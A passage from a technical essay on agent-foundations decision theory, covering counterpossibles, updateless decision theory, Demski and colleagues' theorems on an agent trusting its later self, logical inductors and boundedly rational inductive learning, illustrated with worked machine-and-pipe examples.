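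Some of the modeling advice in *Discovering Agents* leads to the same difficulty. Kenton and colleagues recommend that a modeler know how to measure and intervene on each variable, and that no value of one variable rule out a value of another. Outputs of mathematical functions tend to break both rules. An engineer can force a machine to repair but can't make 6288 + 1048 equal 6000. And if one node stands for 6288 + 1048 and another for 1048 + 6288, most combinations of their values are impossible. The modeler can merge these two nodes, but would need to know all the logical relations between programs to do this in general.

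Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians have long been able to reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein similarly observe that we can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). This thought seems sensible even for someone who has proved that P ≠ NP.

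These examples show that people can reason this way, but not what rule they follow. The mathematicians also don't know that their supposition is false. A parent that can't predict its offspring is in a similar position, but one that has run the program knows what it returns.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction of its behavior would change if its decision procedure returned something else. It does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions. This reply helps most with exact copies. In the pipe example, we can see without a theory of arithmetic that two machines running the same file would both repair. The reply helps less with the valve controller, because the controller doesn't refer to the program.

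They also argue that causal decision theory has a similar problem. A deterministic agent can take only one action, so a causal decision theorist who imagines it taking another is also imagining something that cannot happen. They see such hypothetical scenarios as tools for choosing well, which need not describe possible worlds. They defend their own scenarios by arguing that agents who use them tend to get better results.

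The comparison is fair for a single deterministic agent, but causal decision theorists have a better account of how to learn what their scenarios should contain. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an experimenter could in principle assign actions at random to similar agents and record the results. The experimenter could also assign policies at random. Nobody has described a corresponding experiment for logical interventions, so functional decision theorists cannot yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn what it needs to know. Yudkowsky and Soares write that learning these dependencies from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for their theory.

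MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could probably do almost as well by conditioning on its policy, without intervening. It would need only a probability distribution that includes the policy as a variable. In the pipe example, learning that the first machine's policy is to repair would be strong evidence that the second machine has the same policy.

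## Conditioning on statements about the offspring's policy

A parent that conditions on its offspring's policy doesn't need to know what causes what. It needs probabilities for sentences such as "in clear weather, the machine's program returns 'wait'", and the utility it expects if each sentence is true. Suppose the parent at the remote site hasn't worked out what its machine will do, and gives the four possible policies these probabilities:

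| Policy | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dig if clear, wait in a storm | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Always dig | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Always wait | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Wait if clear, dig in a storm | 0.1 | 0.38 |

If the parent supposes that the machine waits in clear weather, only the bottom two policies remain, and it expects a utility of

(0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.38) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.46.

If it supposes that the machine digs in clear weather, the same calculation with the top two policies gives about 0.706. These values are for the whole job, including storms, whereas EU′(o′, a′) in the earlier proofs was the value of an action in one kind of weather.

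Conditioning also gives answers in cases where logical graphs did not. In the pipe example, when the second machine ran another team's program, repairing was worth either 1.0 or 0.3, depending on whether the two programs counted as one computation. A parent that conditions can evaluate repairing without deciding this, by judging how likely the second machine is to repair if the first machine's program returns "repair". If the parent puts this at 0.9, repairing is worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The same calculation covers imperfect copies and disguised copies, which differ only in this probability.

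The main objection is that conditioning treats a policy as evidence about whatever produced it. Suppose a factory puts a cautious program, which waits in clear weather, into the one machine in five that has a broken drill. Conditioning on the program then gives waiting in clear weather a value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, as conditioning on the machine's action did earlier.

Conditioning on a policy instead of an action avoids some of these errors. If the machine can inspect its own drill, its observation includes the drill's state, and its policy has separate entries for working and broken drills. Learning that the program waits in clear weather whether or not the drill works then gives no information about the drill, so waiting is worth 0.5, the same as under intervention.

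A parent that writes the program itself, without looking at the drill, also knows that its choice of program isn't evidence that the drill is broken. The factory's statistics don't apply to this parent's machine, and conditioning goes wrong only if the parent believes they do. This reply doesn't help a parent that buys a finished machine from the factory and wonders how it would perform with a different program.

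### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues build a theory of trust on this kind of conditioning. An agent making a decision trusts the later self that will make another decision if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. The definition also applies to two separate agents, such as a person and an AI system. According to Demski's profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring program, Demski studies the simpler case of an agent's trust in itself to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI.

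In Fallenstein and Soares's work, the parent compares its offspring with a fallback. Here, the parent compares leaving its offspring alone with forcing it to take a particular action. The offspring might never take that action by itself, so the parent still has to evaluate actions the offspring does not take.

A policy-point is a pair (o, a) of an observation and the action a policy takes in response. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation. They write π* for the policy the agent actually follows, u for utility, and E for the agent's expectations, which may be wrong.

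Each self-modifying action aₘ forces a fixed set of policy-points into the agent's policy. It has a harmless counterpart, âₘ, that looks the same from outside. For example, if aₘ is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, âₘ is the robot pretending to use the iron.

The effective policy, eff(π), produces the same outward behavior as π without any self-modification. To find it, we replace a self-modifying action with its double, change the policy to include the policy-points that the action would have forced, and repeat until no self-modifying actions remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always leads to exactly one policy, which excludes endless chains of modifications and modifications whose combined effect depends on the order in which we remove them.

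When π* appears inside an expectation, as in E(u | π*(o) = a), Demski and colleagues treat it as a term in the agent's own language. The condition then means roughly "I do a", and an agent that hasn't worked out its choice can be unsure whether this is true. This uncertainty lets the agent condition on the statement, even though the statement is false if the agent does something other than a and seems to add nothing if it does a.

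They also use corner quotes to mark where someone outside the sentence fills in a value. In Python, f"Hello, {username}" becomes "Hello, Alice" if the username is Alice. Similarly, π*(o) = ⌜a⌝ becomes "I dig" if a is digging. Without the quotes, the agent can consider a description such as "I do whatever has the highest expected utility", and it can be certain of this without knowing that it will dig.

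### Updateless decision theory

The agents in this theory follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent judges every choice using its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations. It asks which action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows the difference this makes. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $10. An updateless agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

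Before the flip, an agent that updates has a reason to tamper with its later self, because that self will refuse to pay. An updateless agent doesn't, because its later self will judge the request by the same prior.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one policy-point at a time:

π*(o) := argmaxₐ E(u | π*(o) = ⌜a⌝),

where argmax picks out the option with the highest value. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once:

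π* := argmax_π E(u | π* = ⌜π⌝).

Both definitions have π* on both sides. A program can handle this with a quine, a technique that lets it refer to its own source code.

Dai replaced UDT 1.0 because an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn and asks it to press a button again. The agent gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules on both turns.

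Suppose that on each turn the agent is 80% sure that its other press is red, whatever it does now. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red both times and gets $5. It would do the same with any confidence above two-thirds. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, so it presses green both times and gets $10.

The UDT 1.0 agent does not trust its later self, since it would rewire itself on its first turn if it could. Pressing green and forcing its later self to press green is worth $10, while it expects at most $4 from an ordinary press.

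The failure depends on the agent's beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure its two presses will match, whichever color it chooses, values green at $9 and red at $4.50, so it presses green. The failure also disappears if the experimenter doesn't say which turn it is, because both turns then give the same observation and a single policy-point covers both presses.

### Two short theorems

No agent can trust itself in every environment, because an environment might punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with fairness assumptions. For example, they consider it fair for an environment to punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The simplest assumption, Policy Fairness, requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. This assumption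 fails if an inspector fines a robot for rewiring itself but not for behaving the same way without rewiring.

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1), because for any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) contains no self-modifications and has the same value.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every action, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. Powerful agents also couldn't work this way, because they would have far too many policies to compare.

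Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for UDT 1.0, with the further assumption of Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged individually, also looks at least as good as the action the agent takes at the same observation. The effective policy's actions are never self-modifying, and they meet this condition because the effective policy is always as good as the agent's own.

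The button example violates Policy Coordination because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but each green press looks worse than a red one. The theorem assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption." The agent trusts itself because the theorem's assumptions exclude the problems that would give it a reason not to.

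### Theorem 3, line by line

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion as Theorem 2, but its agent has to reason about its own decision procedure. Under the assumption of Limited Self-Modification, a self-modifying action aₘ available at observation o changes exactly one policy-point, (ō, ā), where ō is an observation other than o and ā is not self-modifying.

To keep the formulas short, let

V(a) = E(u | π*(o) = a)

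V(a, a′) = E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(ō) = a′).

The proof also uses two descriptions of what the later self does at ō. "Joint" is its part of the best pair of actions, that is, the a′ for which maxₐ V(a, a′) is highest. "Own" is the action that UDT 1.0 picks at ō by considering that observation alone. With a always ranging over actions that are not self-modifying, the proof runs:

V(aₘ)

= V(âₘ, ā) (Fine-Grained Fairness)

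≤ maxₐ V(a, ā)

≤ maxₐ′ maxₐ V(a, a′)

≤ maxₐ V(a, Joint) (Faith in Joint Argmax)

= maxₐ V(a, Own) (Action Coordination)

= maxₐ V(a) (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).

At the remote site, suppose the parent and the machine are two stages of one UDT 1.0 agent. The early stage can solder a wire that will make it wait in clear weather, or leave its circuits alone. In a storm it will wait in any case. The lines then have the values

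0.50 = 0.50 ≤ 0.50 ≤ 0.74 ≤ 0.74 = 0.74 = 0.74.

Fine-Grained Fairness lets the proof replace "I force my later self to do ā" with "my later self does ā anyway". In the example, soldering the wire must be worth as much as pretending to solder it, given that the machine would wait in clear weather without the wire. The parent can then evaluate a change to its offspring by asking what it would expect if it learned that the offspring would act that way without the change.

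The factory's machines show how this assumption can fail. A machine that waits without the soldered wire probably has a broken drill, so its waiting is worth 0.1 in clear weather. Soldering the wire into an average machine is worth 0.5, because it makes machines with good drills wait too. A parent that relies on Fine-Grained Fairness has to assume that no such difference exists.

The proof would still hold if forcing ā were worth less than having the offspring take it unforced, since it only requires that forcing ā be worth no more. For example, suppose a machine digs only after a calculation that its parent can't carry out. If the machine chooses to dig, digging is probably a good idea, but forcing it to dig provides no such evidence.

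The next two lines hold because a maximum is at least as large as any value it is taken over. The double âₘ is one of the actions that are not self-modifying, so the best of those is worth at least as much. Likewise, ā is one of the actions available at ō, so the best action there is worth at least as much as ā. The paper's wording mixes up these two replacements, but its formulas are right. In the example, replacing waiting with digging raises the value to 0.74.

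So far, the parent has considered particular actions, such as digging. It can instead consider the description "the machine does its part of the best pair", without needing to know which action this is. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that this description is worth at least as much as the best pair of particular actions.

Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain that Joint and Own are the same action. In the button example, this requirement fails when the agent is 80% sure that its other press is red. A later self that considers only its own press then picks red, although the best pair is two green presses.

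Finally, Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that it follows UDT 1.0 at every observation. The agent is therefore already certain that its later self does what UDT 1.0 picks, so the proof can drop that statement. The remaining expression is the value of the agent's best ordinary action when it leaves its later self alone. V(aₘ) is no higher than this value, so the agent does not strictly prefer the modification.

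An appendix to the paper gives an earlier version of the theorem, with a condition called Naive Action Coordination. Under this condition, learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. This excludes the button problem entirely, because the best button to press, green or red, is the one that matches the other press. The version in the main text has a less strict coordination condition, which can hold in the button problem if the agent expects its other press to be green.

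### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

But an agent that expects a green press can still want to rewire itself. Suppose it is 90% sure that its other press is green. Pressing green is then worth $9, while pressing green and forcing the other press to be green is worth $10. The agent is sure that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not quite sure that UDT 1.0 will pick green. If it describes its later self's choice as whatever UDT 1.0 picks, it expects $1 less than it would from the best pair of particular actions, so Faith in Joint Argmax fails.

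Demski and colleagues recognize that this assumption is strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent does not need to know its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be at least as high as if it knew the action. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

For an agent whose probabilities obey the ordinary rules, the assumption is even more demanding. If the agent leaves its later self alone, its expected value is an average over the actions its later self might take, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. That average can equal the highest value only if all the weight is on actions with that value. Given the theorem's other assumptions, the agent must therefore be certain that its later self will take an action the agent already rates as best, though it can be unsure which one if several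 are tied. Every worse action then has probability zero, and ordinary conditional probability leaves its value undefined.

The result is useful even if the assumption holds only approximately. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, proves that if the description falls short of the best pair by at most ε, the agent's preference for a self-modification is also at most ε. In the button example, both amounts are $1. The follow-up then considers how learning might reduce ε over time.

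Some of the proof's expectations contain other expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues point to a framework by Paul Christiano and others that allows this without contradiction. But no computer could feasibly run that framework, so a theorem that used it would still be unrealistic.

The theorem also covers only self-modifications that always succeed and that each change a single policy-point, while loading a new program into a machine could change its action at every observation. The theorem therefore applies to a parent deciding whether to overrule its offspring in one situation, but not to one choosing between two complete designs.

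Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax the limit on self-modification considerably, but not remove it. If a modification changes an agent's behavior forever, the agent will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time, so it can't fully learn whether the modification was good.

### Where the prior comes from

The conditional values in these proofs all depend on the agent's prior, and UDT doesn't provide one. To draw a causal graph, the parent has to state how the site works, and anyone who knows the site can check the graph. A prior over policies can be coherent and still contain strange beliefs, such as a high probability that the other press is red.

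An updateless agent never replaces its prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes a version of the criticism that such an agent therefore can't learn, and describes a compromise in which the agent can change its probabilities somewhat without fully updating on the evidence. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* rejects the idea that updatelessness means refusing to learn. On this view, an updateless agent can safely take in information, because the information doesn't stop it from coordinating with the selves it might have been.

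Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that an updateless agent can respond to evidence. Omega's coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega flips it several times as a demonstration before the flip that counts. Suppose that if that flip lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration flips. The agent should then use the demonstration to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay if 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11. An agent that updated on the demonstration would do the same.

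Suppose Omega instead averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Deciding to pay after any one series of flips then raises the chance of getting $100 across all of them. The coin is fair on average, so the agent should pay no matter which flips it saw. It should update on evidence as much as Omega does.

To explain the general rule, Demski and colleagues split the expected utility by observation. For any condition φ,

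E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

Suppose φ is about what the agent does after one particular observation. If φ has little effect on either the probabilities of the observations or the expected utility after the other observations, an updateless agent chooses almost as if it had updated on that observation.

The parent at the remote site is close to this case. If it supposes that the machine waits in clear weather instead of digging, the contribution from clear weather falls from 0.54 to 0.30. The contribution from storms also falls, from about 0.166 to 0.160, because this parent believes a machine that waits in clear weather is slightly less likely to wait in a storm. The comparison between waiting and digging therefore depends almost entirely on how well each works in clear weather, as it did for a parent using EU′.

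This doesn't make every prior a good one. An agent with limited computing power may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about facts it has not yet calculated, and Demski and colleagues call commitments based on such beliefs questionable. They want the agent to treat the results of later calculations the way it treats Omega's demonstration flips, but they do not yet know which conditions on its beliefs would achieve this. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

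### Messages instead of modifications

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes the sharp line between self-modifying actions and other actions. In the *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, he calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems assumed that self-modifying actions had known effects and always worked. In the new paper, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the situation of Soares's parent when installation can fail. It also covers accidents, in which an action not intended as a modification damages the agent.

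The idea of communication came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested after a talk by Demski that instances of UDT might send each other messages. In his working notes (abramdemski, 2025), Demski says he started from an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong and discarded several drafts of a formal version.

The button example shows how messages could help. Suppose the agent can press green on its first turn and leave a note saying so, which its later self will see and believe. The note becomes part of the later self's observation, at which green is worth $10 and red nothing, so UDT 1.0 picks green. If the agent is certain on its first turn that its later self will reason this way, pressing green and leaving the note is worth $10, the same as rewiring itself.

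Now suppose writing the note and rewiring each have a 5% chance of disrupting the later self so that it presses red. Both are then worth 0.95 × $10 = $9.50, and the agent still has no reason to prefer rewiring. If rewiring is riskier than writing, the agent should write the note.

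## Learning the value of the offspring's actions from experience

The parent can use causal graphs, logical dependence or priors over policies to assign a value to an action its offspring never takes, but if that value is wrong, the parent may never find out from the offspring's behavior. In the fourth approach, the agent treats every such value as an estimate and corrects it by sometimes trying the action.

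One argument for this approach is that the other approaches also depend on experience. A parent that understands how ice melts can fill in the row for waiting without watching a machine wait, but someone first had to observe ice melting. A theory of learning is meant to explain how an agent gets from observations to values, while the other theories start from values the agent already has.

### Logical inductors

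What an offspring's program will do is a mathematical fact that the parent hasn't worked out, so the parent has to learn about mathematics as well as about empirical facts such as the weather. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, algorithms that learn probabilities for mathematical statements. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade contracts that pay 1 if a statement is true, and the price of a contract serves as the statement's probability. The market must not allow any efficient trader to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

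A tiling theorem holds for agents that use these probabilities. On each turn, such an agent takes action 0 or 1, whichever has the higher expected utility given its past actions and its own future choices. By the theorem, the agent expects, in the limit, no gain from letting any efficient rule choose its actions for a fixed number of turns.

The proof starts with a single turn. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, so B's action can't have a higher one. For two turns, the agent considers what it will expect after following B once. It will then expect its own choice to be at least as good as B's, and a logical inductor's present expectations agree in the limit with what it expects its later expectations to be. Repeating this argument proves the result for any fixed number of turns, but not for a number that keeps growing, because the small errors on each turn may not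 shrink fast enough.

The theorem requires that distant actions matter little: for any tolerance, some finite number of actions must determine the utility to within that tolerance. For example, if the first action can change the utility by at most 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, then all the actions from the twentieth onward together change it by less than 0.000002. All rules would then be worth almost the same late in the sequence, which would make the theorem trivial, so the proof rescales utility on each turn to make the remaining differences count.

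The agent must also learn that "whatever I do next" has the same value as the particular action it will take, even after a few turns in which some other rule chose its actions. This assumes that the agent is somewhat competent in situations it would not have reached by itself.

The form of the utility function is a more serious limitation. The function takes any infinite sequence of actions and returns a number, so the agent can replace an action it took with one it didn't and recalculate. This assumes that the problem of counterfactuals is already solved. The function also can't represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds a smaller sum. An agent with this kind of utility function learns to take both boxes, because taking both is better in every recalculation.

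The rival rule B must also be simple enough for the agent to work out B's actions in advance, so the theorem does not fully satisfy the Vingean principle.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to remove some of these limits by having the agent condition on its action. On each turn, the agent chooses both an action and the program that will act next. The argument concludes that an expected-utility maximizer will keep choosing expected-utility maximizers, given four assumptions:

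1. "I take an action" is worth as much as the particular action the agent takes.
2. The environment is fair, so learning which program chose an action isn't bad news about what the action achieves.
3. The agent can compute what a rival program would do and copy it.
4. The agent trusts its later expectations, even after supposing that it takes a certain action.

The first assumption fails for a causal agent that plays against a perfect predictor. The agent names heads or tails and loses if the predictor has named the same side. After many losses, the agent values heads and tails at 0.5 each, because it calculates that the other side would have won. But it values "I name a side" at 0, because it always loses.

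The third assumption explains why the agent has no reason to switch programs. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program contains all the steps. If the agent can find out the program's next step, it copies that step and keeps its own way of deciding. Otherwise, it has a reason to hand over control to the program, even in a fair environment.

One commenter objected to the fourth assumption because some true statements have no proof, and a logical inductor never becomes certain of them. The post's author replied that the proof needs the assumption only for facts that the agent soon observes, such as its own action, but later became less confident that it holds for every condition. The proof also relies on exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. Untaken actions are also a problem for the proof. Occasional exploration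 would keep their probabilities above zero but would break a step of the proof.

### Testing hypotheses by following them

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this trouble by leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, the agent chooses an option, estimates the option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward received in its tests minus the total it promised in them.

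A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and the hypothesis's record in those tests must fall without limit. The agent can therefore reject such a hypothesis forever only if it keeps finding evidence against it.

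Suppose the machine at the remote site works on many clear days, and each day's choice affects only that day. It starts by waiting, with an estimate of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends digging and promises 0.85, which is more than 0.5, so the machine has to test it. Digging succeeds with probability 0.9, so the record rises by 0.05 per test on average. The machine therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually stay at 0.85 or above. By the first condition, it must also earn that much. If it digs on a fraction f of days, it earns 0.9f + 0.5(1 − f), which is at least 0.85 only if f is at least 0.875. With hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.9, the required fraction approaches 1.

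The conditions also let the machine reject hypotheses that promise too much. A hypothesis that recommends waiting and promises 0.95 loses 0.45 per test on average, so the machine can reject it. A machine that believed the 0.95 without testing it would wait on every clear day.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, but can't bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which on day n can be 1/(n · i²) for the i-th hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one with a bad record can eventually be tested again. But the daily allowance shrinks toward zero, so these tests become rare. The first hypothesis receives about 14 in its first million days, which is enough for only a few dozen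 tests if it loses about 0.4 on each.

If some option always gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and that minimum, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average of these minimums. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options with random rewards. A parent could therefore expect this kind of offspring to do at least as well in the long run as if it always waited. The parent would need to know the reward from waiting on days when the offspring waits, but not the reward waiting would have given on days when the offspring digs.

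Leaving out the rewards of untaken options also avoids a contradiction. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew the value of both options would always want the one it wasn't going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option because the second gives 0 whenever the agent tries it, and it never has to decide whether it missed a reward of 1.

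Many theories of learning use regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing better, to measure how well it does. In a version of Newcomb's problem by Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent with less regret earns less reward. If an agent takes the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have given 1. An agent that always takes the second option earns only 0.25 and has no regret. Boundedly rational inductive agents learn to take the first option.

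The guarantees hold only in the limit, so a parent can't use them to predict how well its offspring will do in the first year or how many bad actions it will try. The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. It is myopic, meaning it learns to maximize the reward of the current decision and ignores the effects on later decisions.

### Learning to trust a later self

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* uses these agents to weaken the assumptions behind Demski and colleagues' third theorem. It focuses on Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that an agent values "my later self does its part of the best pair" at least as highly as the best pair of particular actions.

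The document is on the personal website of Ed, who researches alignment and quantitative finance and is working toward a PhD in mathematics. Ed's projects include a paper on "cyclic ablation", a way of repeatedly removing a concept from a language model. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) describes such a method, so Eduard Kapelko probably wrote both the paper and the document. The document is one researcher's attempt to extend a theorem that Demski and colleagues call a sketch, and some of its steps are less secure than others.

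The treatment of the error is sound. The original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax to justify only one line, and any error in that line passes through the later lines without being multiplied. A further theorem also allows errors in the next two lines, and it limits the agent's preference for modifying itself to the sum of the three errors. If they are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, that preference is at most 0.04.

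To show that the first error shrinks, the document considers an agent that faces the same two decisions repeatedly. For each pair of actions, one hypothesis recommends the pair and promises slightly less reward than the pair is worth. A boundedly rational inductive agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis for the best pair, so its average reward approaches that pair's value and its average shortfall approaches zero.

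In the button example, two green presses pay $10 and every other pair pays at least $5 less. Once the average shortfall is below $0.05, the agent has pressed green twice in at least 99% of rounds. The agent can still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

This agent chooses both presses together, while the original theorem is about UDT 1.0, which chooses each press separately and can end up with two red presses. A later lemma also has the agent choose each action separately, so the document must explain why the two methods should agree. At first it assumes that the agent's action at one observation gives no information about its action at the other.

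A counterexample in the document shows why it needs something like this. Suppose the machine first either charges its battery or saves power, and later either digs or waits:

| | Later digs | Later waits |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Save power | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Charging is better by 0.1 in each column. If the machine later digs with probability q whatever it does first, charging is worth 0.2 + 0.7q and saving power is worth 0.1 + 0.7q, so charging is always better. But if it waits whenever it has charged and digs whenever it has saved power, charging is worth 0.2 and saving power 0.8. Saving power is then better, even though charging is better in each column, because the machine's later action depends on its first.

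Whether the machine should save power depends on why charging and waiting go together. If the charger blocks the drill, charging causes the machine to wait, and 0.2 is the right value. If an old fault makes some machines both charge and wait, the 0.2 mostly measures the fault, as with the broken drills. Watching the machines can't show which explanation is true, but an engineer could make some of them charge and see whether they then dig.

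The document also offers a condition that does not require independence. The action the agent really takes at one observation must be best whatever it does at the other. The remote site meets this condition:

| | Wait in a storm | Dig in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Dig if clear | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Wait if clear | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The best machine digs in clear weather, which is better in both columns. According to the lemma, choosing the storm action separately then gives the same result as choosing the best pair. Either way, the machine waits in a storm. The proof does not depend on what the machine would do in a storm if it waited in clear weather, so it avoids conditioning on an event with probability zero.

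However, the lemma still depends partly on untaken actions. Its condition compares the two rows, so the agent needs the 0.50 and the 0.38, which belong to policies this machine doesn't follow. The proof also has a gap, because it derives the separate value of a storm action only if that action has positive probability, while its conclusion covers every storm action. If the agent is certain that it will wait in a storm, the value of digging there is still undefined.

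The document's last approach is exploration. The agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but on a shrinking fraction of rounds. It then learns the whole table, and the proof no longer needs independence or the condition on rows. An agent that acts only once can't use this approach.

### Changes that cannot be undone

Exploration is less useful for a self-modification, because the agent may not be able to reverse it. According to the document, however, the agent never has to carry one out. Under the assumption of Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering a wire has the same value as pretending to solder it and then taking the action the wire would force. The agent can try this pretense as often as it likes.

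But this only works if the assumption is true, and the agent can't test the assumption by pretending. If the heat of the soldering iron damages a nearby circuit, the agent will see good results every time it pretends and find out about the damage only after it solders the wire.

Without outside help, no learner can be sure of avoiding every irreversible mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows this with two environments that are identical except that the two actions are swapped. Suppose a machine must permanently install one of two programs. In one environment, program A earns 0.9 a day and program B earns nothing, and in the other the earnings are reversed. If the machine chooses A with probability p, it loses an average of 0.9(1 − p) a day in the first environment and 0.9p in the second. At least one of these losses is 0.45 or more, however long the machine keeps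 learning.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time from then on. Learning algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Boundedly rational inductive agents have a similar weakness. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a permanent rewrite and promising a reward of 1, the agent has to test it. The agent is myopic, so it ignores what the rewrite will do to later rewards.

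One remedy is to let the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on regret for agents that can do this in a certain class of environments, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a related result for agents with a mentor. The parent could be the adviser, but its knowledge of which actions are safe would have to come from somewhere other than watching the offspring try the dangerous ones, as it did for the unused rows of a causal graph. An offspring smarter than its parent may also run into traps that the parent doesn't recognize.

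A parent with many identical machines can also rewrite one permanently and watch what happens, leaving the others alone. The parent can repeat the experiment on another machine, even though it can't undo the rewrite on the first. This doesn't help if the rewritten machine can damage the whole site, or if the harm appears only after the parent has stopped watching.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

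A parent might also get the values from an offspring that has already learned them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can query the policy of a sufficiently capable agent can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ recovered from the policy then satisfies

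|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method covers every action in every state, including actions the machine would not take when pursuing its usual goal. To estimate the value of waiting in clear weather, the parent can give the machine a goal with two alternatives: wait on 20 clear days and succeed at most r times, or wait on 20 clear days and succeed more than r times. The machine's first action has to show which alternative it is pursuing. If waiting succeeds half the time, an optimal machine switches from the second alternative to the first when r reaches 10. If waiting succeeds 30% of the time, it switches when r reaches 6. The parent needs to see only the first action for each r, so the machine never has to complete the 20 days.

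If δ is 0.1, n is 100 and the true value of waiting is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075. The recovered value is therefore between 0.425 and 0.575, within the range that Fallenstein and Soares's proof allows for the best machine.

The parent gets the answers from what the machine would do under other goals, so it learns much less from a machine that can pursue only its usual goal. If such a machine digs in clear weather, the parent can infer that waiting is worth no more than 0.9, assuming the machine chooses well. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy gives no information about these probabilities.

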